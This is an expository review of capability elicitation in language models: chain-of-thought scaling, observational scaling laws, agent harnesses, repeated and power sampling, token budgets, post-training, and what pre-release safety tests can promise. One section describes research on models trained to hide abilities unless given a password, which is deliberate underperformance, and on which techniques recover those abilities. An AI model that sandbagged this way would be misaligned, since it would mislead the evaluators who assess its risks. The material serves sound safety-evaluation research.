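The simplest way to predict an untested combination of model size and elicitation technique is to add their separate effects, assuming no interaction. Suppose researchers had tested both PaLM models without chain of thought but only the 8B model with it. They would know that the larger model scored 17.9% and that chain of thought lowered the smaller model's score by 0.8 points, so they would predict 17.1% for the larger model with chain of thought. The actual score was 56.9%, so their prediction would be too low by 39.8 points, which is the size of the interaction.

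Extrapolating the trend across model sizes doesn't solve this problem if there are only a few sizes. An S-shaped curve fitted to the 8B and 62B scores without chain of thought predicts 18.6% at 540B, close to the real 17.9%. The same kind of curve fitted to the scores with chain of thought predicts 83%, which is 26 points too high. Two sizes on either side of a threshold are a poor basis for predicting how fast the gain will grow above it.

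Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed the shortage of model sizes by combining many families. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, then looked for a few weighted combinations of these scores that explained most of the differences between the models. The first, a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasises mathematics and code and a third mainly for programming brought the total to about 97%.

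Their model has two parts. If S is a model's ability on these measures and C its training compute, then for a given test

logit(score) ≈ a + b·S, and S ≈ c + d·log C,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The constants c and d differ between model families, because some families get more ability out of the same compute, but a and b are the same for every family. This lets researchers use models from different developers as points on one curve, and they don't need to know how much compute a model took.

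To predict a technique's gain, researchers can fit a and b once for scores without the technique and again, as a′ and b′, for scores with it. With a single measure of ability, the two curves cross at

S* = (a − a′)/(b′ − b).

If b′ is greater than b, the technique hurts models with less ability than S* and helps models with more. The threshold is then a level of ability, not a number of parameters. If PaLM's longer training gave it more ability, this would explain why chain of thought helped PaLM 8B on most tests but not the similarly sized LaMDA model.

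Ruan and colleagues report that they fitted curves only to models weaker than Meta's Llama 2 7B and could reliably predict how much stronger models would gain from chain of thought and from voting over several chains. That is good evidence against the claim that untested combinations of model and technique are unpredictable. However, the study covers techniques that already existed, and the researchers had to test the weaker models with each technique first.

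The method also assumes that models with the same measured ability respond to a technique in the same way. Post-training can make this assumption false. For example, curves fitted to base models from before 2024 would overestimate the gain from a chain-of-thought prompt in models that already reason without one. Ruan and colleagues left instruction-tuned models out of their main analysis to avoid such complications, though they analyzed them separately and report similar results for the measures of ability.

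### An improvement that nobody measured this way

Many engineers felt that AI agents suddenly became much more useful around the end of 2025. Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, discussed why in *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes him as saying that the harness changed, post-training changed a little and new pre-trained models arrived, and that it was hard to tell which of these caused the jump.

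McAteer thinks the models and the harnesses improved together until models became reliable enough for harnesses that gave them a lot of freedom. He compares this with the agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, whose harnesses required more than the models could do. At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. As in the step model for chain of thought, a modest rise in reliability per step would sharply raise the completion rate. This plausibly explains the change, but a harness that recovered from more errors would produce the same improvement with the same model.

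A controlled test would compare old and new versions of all three components, which makes eight combinations. The credit each change gets could depend on which of the six possible orders the changes are added in. Developers could run most of these combinations, but outsiders usually can't, because companies release a model with its post-training already done. Developers also train models for particular harnesses, so a new model in an old harness may do badly for reasons that have little to do with its general ability. Without such a test, people can only judge by impression how large the jump is and how much of it is due to scale.

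### What it means for a model to have an ability

How to divide the credit for PaLM's improvement depends on what counts as a model's ability. If ability means what a model can do when it answers immediately, PaLM 540B could solve 17.9% of GSM8K, and chain of thought raised that to 56.9%. Ability could instead mean the best score that any known technique can get from a model. On that view, PaLM 540B could already solve 56.9% before anyone prompted it to reason, PaLM 8B's ability is 4.9%, the better of its scores with and without chain of thought, and the whole 52.0-point difference comes from the larger model and its training.

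The second view is more useful for safety testing, since a tester wants to know what a determined user could achieve. But nobody can try every technique, so if a model fails with all the ones tried, it may lack the ability or the tester may have missed the right technique.

Researchers can study this by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, used models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because the password restores the ability, the researchers know the model has it and can count how often a technique brings it out without the password. The paper also introduced a new kind of hidden-ability model based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing on certain tasks.

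On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal values while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the new kind of model. The paper also found signs that combining techniques works better than using one, and recommends fine-tuning where testers have the access.

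A tester who had tried only prompts on the coding task would have concluded that the model couldn't write the code. A model can therefore have an ability that a whole class of techniques fails to reveal. This doesn't show that small language models in 2022 had similar hidden abilities, because these test models were deliberately given their abilities and then trained to suppress them, whereas PaLM 8B probably never learned to carry out the steps reliably.

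Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell whether a technique revealed an ability or taught it. Nye and colleagues trained a 40M model on 100,000 worked additions, and most people would say that it learned to add. If ten examples had been enough, it would be more natural to say that the model could already add and had learned what the researchers wanted. With hidden-ability models, researchers can check this directly by giving the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the fine-tuning taught the ability. Nobody has such a comparison for an ordinary model, and there is no agreed number of examples at which revealing becomes teaching.

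### Techniques that don't exist yet

Even a balanced design that includes every existing harness and prompt can't include techniques that nobody has invented. The best score over all known techniques is therefore a lower bound on what a model could do, and its distance from the true limit is unknown. The methods in this section don't remove this problem, because Hardy and colleagues' reliabilities apply only to new harnesses that resemble those in their data, and Ruan and colleagues' method needs scores from weaker models that have already used the technique.

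Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for later techniques by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. Developers can estimate the size of this buffer from past gains on older models if new techniques add about the same at every model size. But if new techniques help larger models more, as chain of thought did in 2022, that estimate will be too small for the next model.

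## Whether new techniques keep improving older models

A model's parameters stay the same after its release unless somebody trains it further, but the techniques for using it keep changing. More than a year after GPT-J came out, *Ask Me Anything* raised the model's few-shot results by an average of 41%. If gains like that are common, developers need a large safety buffer of the kind Davidson and colleagues recommend, but if they are rare, a model's score at release stays roughly accurate.

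There is an argument for each answer. Let s be a model's score without a technique, from 0 to 1, so that its headroom is 1 − s. The gain is then

G = h(1 − s),

where h is the share of the headroom that the technique recovers. If h is the same for every model, weak models gain most. With h at 0.5, a model that scores 0.2 gains 0.4, and a model that scores 0.8 gains 0.1. But if a technique requires an ability that weak models lack, their h is zero or negative, and their headroom is no use to them. Chain of thought fitted this second case in 2022. On GSM8K it recovered nearly half of PaLM 540B's headroom and less than a quarter of PaLM 62B's, and it lowered PaLM 8B's score.

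Most of the evidence compares weaker and stronger models at one point in time, and few studies follow one model for years. The comparisons are still relevant to older models, because researchers usually develop new techniques on models stronger than those already in use.

### Harnesses for a model that stays the same

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an estimate of how much GPT-4 had improved since its main training run. METR ran versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service and answering questions with the help of a browser. The simplest harness let the model run only Bash and Python commands. The most elaborate one added browsing and file editing. At every step, it had the model propose eight actions and carried out the one rated highest by a second model,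 which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

| GPT-4 version | Harness | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simplest | 5 ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30 ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38 ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness. METR's work on the harness added 8 points, about 11% of the remaining headroom, but this gain wasn't statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has competently fine-tuned the model for this kind of work.

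The 26 points may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and left out some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent had scored zero. The 8 points may be too low because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service and left several obvious techniques untried. The study also doesn't establish whether the weaker model gained less from better harnesses, since METR designed them for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

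METR developed its harnesses without using any of the 195 tasks, which is an advantage over most measurements of harnesses because the 8 points measure improvement that carried over to new tasks. Two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the software library LangChain, carried over badly. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model, although METR had to adapt them to its own system first.

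Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found much larger gains. They asked other models, which they call builders, to write a harness for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its parameters. The tests were four sets of questions about what the people in a story know, believe or want. In one set, BigToM, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change. Each builder could test and revise its harness on 195 questions with answers, and the researchers then scored the finished harness on a set of 3,900.

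GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a harness. With one, it averaged 0.763 over 57 runs with different builders, a gain of 0.275. Every run beat 0.488, and the best reached 0.912. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 0.619 without a harness, so adding a harness to the smaller model raised the score more, on average, than switching to the larger model.

Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for a stronger model, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash. The table compares the two models with the same five builders.

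| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With harness | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| MMToM-QA (goals inferred from actions) | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM (several people's goals) | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.871 |

The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained 0.262 and the stronger one, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained 0.110. As shares of headroom, the gains were close, at 51% and 46%, which fits the headroom argument. Gemini-3.5-flash got worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, while GPT-5.4-mini got worse in none. Qian and colleagues suggest that extra prompts and rules can disturb answers that a model would otherwise get right.

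Across all the matched runs, the gain on a test rose with the headroom (r = 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). The researchers call this a headroom law, but part of the correlation follows from how the gain is calculated. If a harness answered every question with its own code and never called the model, every model would get the same final score. The gain would be that score minus the model's original one, so the weakest model would show the largest gain.

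Some of the harnesses came close to this. Qian and colleagues tracked where the answers came from in 18 of the runs. In three, code answered at least 98% of the questions, and the scores ran from 0.88 to 0.91. Overall, scores tended to be higher when code answered a larger share of the questions (r = 0.72). Such a gain is good evidence about the builder and the test but weak evidence about abilities that GPT-5.4-mini had all along. GPT-5.4-mini's gain of 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote its own harness is fairer evidence of hidden ability, although some of those harnesses also answered many questions in code.

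These gains probably wouldn't carry over to other tasks. The 195 practice questions came from the same four sets as the test questions, and 54 of the 57 harnesses first identified which set a question came from and then used rules written for that set. Most of those rules wouldn't apply to questions from a different set.

### Taking many answers from one model

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to get more out of a model whose parameters stay fixed. The user asks for many independent answers and keeps one that passes a check. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ per attempt, the expected share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, called coverage, is the average over all problems of

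1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage for models from 70M to 70B parameters. The table gives some of their results. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains real bugs in open-source software.

| Model | Test | One attempt (%) | Many attempts (%) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.27 | 57 | 10,000 |
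| Gemma 2B | CodeContests | 0.02 | 7.1 | 10,000 |
| Pythia, eight sizes from 70M to 12B | CodeContests | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9 | 56 | 250 |

Smaller models showed some of the sharpest rises, so repeated sampling favours weak models, as the headroom argument predicts. Pythia on CodeContests is the exception. Sampling achieves nothing if pᵢ is zero or far below one in ten thousand. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. Its size is unlikely to be the cause, since the 12B Pythia failed while the 2B Gemma succeeded.

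The 57% for Pythia 160M is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted any attempt with the right final answer as correct, and many MATH answers are short numbers. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing a particular number would almost certainly guess it at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The user also has to pick out the right answer. For code, a set of tests can do this, and the score then equals coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Ordinary mathematics problems usually have no such check. When the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Its score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% when the final answer was picked by majority vote or by a model trained to rate answers. An older model can therefore gain a lot from later improvements in checking, even if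 nobody finds a better way of prompting it.

Within a model family, each model's coverage rose at about the same rate with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but from a different starting point. Moving to a larger model was therefore roughly like multiplying the number of attempts by a constant. For the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always covered more of MATH and GSM8K than the 70B version, but the 70B version almost always covered more of CodeContests.

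A newer method changes how a base model chooses a single answer. Let p(y) be the probability the model gives to a whole answer y. Power sampling picks answers with probability

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With α at 4, an answer twice as probable as another comes up 16 times as often. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there are far too many possible texts. Instead, the software writes an answer, rewrites it from a randomly chosen point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two probabilities, repeating this many times.

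*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduced the method and reported that base models using it did about as well on reasoning tests as models trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes better. If so, some of what reinforcement learning adds was already available in the base model. The original procedure is slow, which Guo, Guo and colleagues attribute in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) to the fact that it often rewrites at points where the model had only one likely continuation. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a faster version that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, on mathematics, science and programming.

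Power sampling did much less for a small model on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to the 4B base model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, the model scored 13.75% with power sampling, 13.33% when it always took the most probable token, and 9.58% with ordinary sampling. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the scores were 10.00%, 11.11% and 10.00%, in the same order. Power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended without a result from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

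A likely reason is that power sampling favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. That helps when the right answer is among them, as it often is for a good base model on moderately hard questions. On AIME, a 4B base model may assign higher probability to fluent wrong answers or repeated text. This would be a threshold in the same sense as for the 2022 techniques, but results from one model on 120 problems aren't enough to locate it.

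### Larger token budgets

An agent's token budget limits how much text it can read and write during a task. Like a better prompt, a larger budget is a technique that leaves the model unchanged, and it has become practical as the cost of running models has fallen. The performance of METR's 2024 GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Newer agents can make use of a hundred times as many.

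In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. Both older and newer models solved more tasks, but the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until recently, larger budgets had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failed step.

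McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this to other fields. Their main experiment used three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4). Every model ran in the same simple harness, which summarised old history when the text grew too long and let the model submit answers repeatedly. The harness had two versions, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. They added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, for a partly different set of models.

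A model counted as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of tokens before the limit, its score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Token limit | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 10M | All 6 |
| Capture-the-flag (finding a secret in a vulnerable system) | 50M | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack with 32 steps) | 100M | 3 of 5 |
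| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 10M | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 5M | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10M | None of 6 |

The clearest sign of a threshold is on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the rest. However, the test included only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 percentage points. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its abilities. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but it had already completed most of the steps.

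On other tests, the older models kept improving with larger budgets. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was still improving at 50M tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4 was one of the two models still improving at the budget limit when it learned whether its answers were right, but it levelled off without that feedback. A model that seems to have reached its limit may only lack information that a better harness could supply. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat weak results from larger budgets as a property of their set-up, not as proof that a model can't do better.

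They also looked at why newer models do better. For each model, they counted the tasks it solved in at least two separate attempts and measured how often it solved them. Newer models solved more tasks on all six tests in this analysis, and solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. Token efficiency improved less consistently. Giving an older model more tokens therefore doesn't let it solve everything a newer one can, because it fails some tasks in nearly every attempt.

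AISI has also reported steady gains among much older models. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, and found that gains did not level off as token budgets grew. Raising the budget from 10M to 100M tokens improved results by up to 59%. With 10M tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the longer attack, compared with 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. An old model may therefore keep improving with larger budgets but still complete few of the steps.

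Large budgets may also help more on cybersecurity tasks than on most others. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, almost doubling the typical budget added only 0.3 points on average.

### Training an existing base model further

Further training changes a model's parameters, but it counts as light elicitation when it costs little compared with the main training run. In METR's study, OpenAI's post-training added 26 points to GPT-4's score. A later example is DeepSeek's R1, which was made by training DeepSeek-V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning. R1 has the same number of parameters as V3 and scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

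Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model OLMoE, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly extracts and strengthens useful behaviour the base model already learned from its training text. His example is a second round of post-training for OLMoE, which raised its average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its original training unchanged.

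The opposing view is that post-training teaches new skills. Its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a data set that researchers used to improve a model's mathematics by fine-tuning it on up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of the gain came from the first examples, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now works far better than fine-tuning on those millions of examples. He concedes that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know whether a skill is new to a model.

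Comparing a few thousand problems with millions of examples can understate how much training the model gets. In reinforcement learning a model attempts each problem many times, so a few thousand problems can produce millions of attempts to learn from. But the dispute over whether further training reveals a skill or teaches it matters little for predicting what an old model might do in a year, because anyone with the model, the method and enough computing power can get the result either way.

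Lambert also says that larger base models can absorb a wider range of changes than smaller ones, so post-training improves them faster. This favours the threshold argument, but he presents it as common experience among developers and gives no measurements for models of different sizes.

### The best score at a fixed training compute

If new techniques steadily got more out of the same amount of training, the best score at a given training compute should rise from year to year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 5,000 sets of published results and more than 2,000 that they added, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve showing the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute used to train the base model. They used this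 threshold rather than the single best score because a few scores are always abnormally high.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the best attainable score hadn't moved, 98% of the newer models should have fallen below the old curve. On four of the six tests, covering general reasoning and expert knowledge, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. The curve kept rising on the hardest problems in MATH, and it rose a little, early on, for a test of following instructions.

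The stability on four tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. A share of 96% would count as stable, even though twice as many models as expected would be beating the old curve. Ignoring compute and using one fixed score per test gave an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve, so the check can't detect small movements.

The rise in mathematics came mainly from models with a lot of training compute, with little sign of improvement at smaller amounts, which fits the threshold argument. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the best attainable score for a 13B model on the same problems rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. The two findings may be compatible because developers now train small models on far more text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a 13B model takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs to train on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ on 15 trillion, so a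 13B model of 2026 may belong at the high end of the compute scale.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on stored knowledge, the estimate for 13B models rose only from 0.15 to 0.52, and larger models kept their lead. Base models without post-training were already close to the best attainable score on this test, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. This suggests that later training methods can improve an old model's reasoning much more than its knowledge.

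None of these figures measures how an older model improves as new techniques appear. A newer model with the same training compute usually has better training data as well as better post-training, so a rising curve overstates what later techniques would do for an older base model. But the study also misses some gains, because Zhang and colleagues ran every model through the same standard test procedure, which couldn't pick up improvements from new harnesses, repeated sampling or larger token budgets.

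### What a test at release can promise

METR addresses this uncertainty with a safety margin, much like Davidson and colleagues' buffer. The margin allows for improvements made before the next test, either by the developer or, if someone steals the model's weights (its parameters), by outsiders. METR expected substantial further gains to be possible, although its 8-point gain from a year of harness work might suggest that a small margin is enough for a model that already has good post-training.

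Later events suggest it was right to. In METR's study, agents stopped improving well before 50 million tokens, so a margin based on that study would have made no allowance for larger budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Testing with a large budget doesn't fully solve this, because the agent decides when to submit and may stop with most of its budget unused.

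*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains when a test can support a firmer promise. It treats elicitation as a way to find an upper limit on what a model will do in a particular deployment, where both the model and the setting are fixed. To find out what human users might achieve, the developer hires a team to work on the problem and checks whether the team is more capable than the people it represents. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more capable than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

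The limit holds only while the setting stays the same. Redwood proposes that developers forecast improvements in technique, or repeat the test as harnesses and post-training methods advance. The hired team can read the same new research as the terrorists, so it keeps its advantage as long as the developer asks it to test again. A single run is cheap, at about $10 on average for AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

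Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task can make such a limit more secure, but Redwood warns that it can fail. If people write the training examples, the model learns to work as people do, which may not be how it works best. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate the humans might have done worse.

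How well a developer can keep such a promise depends on who else can use each technique.

| Technique | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Prompts, harnesses, repeated sampling, larger token budgets | Ordinary use of the model |
| Power sampling | The probabilities of the model's tokens, and a way to restart an answer partway through |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service run by the developer |
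| Activation steering, and most reinforcement learning | Usually the weights |

If the model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders can use the techniques in the first row, and the developer can watch for new ones, retest the model and restrict access. Once the weights are public, outsiders can use the techniques in every row, and the developer can't take the model back. Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team to substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

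New techniques may improve a model soon after its release. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and released R1, which was trained from V3's base model, the following month. A test of V3 at its release, with the prompts and harnesses of the time, would have needed a margin wide enough to cover R1's capabilities.
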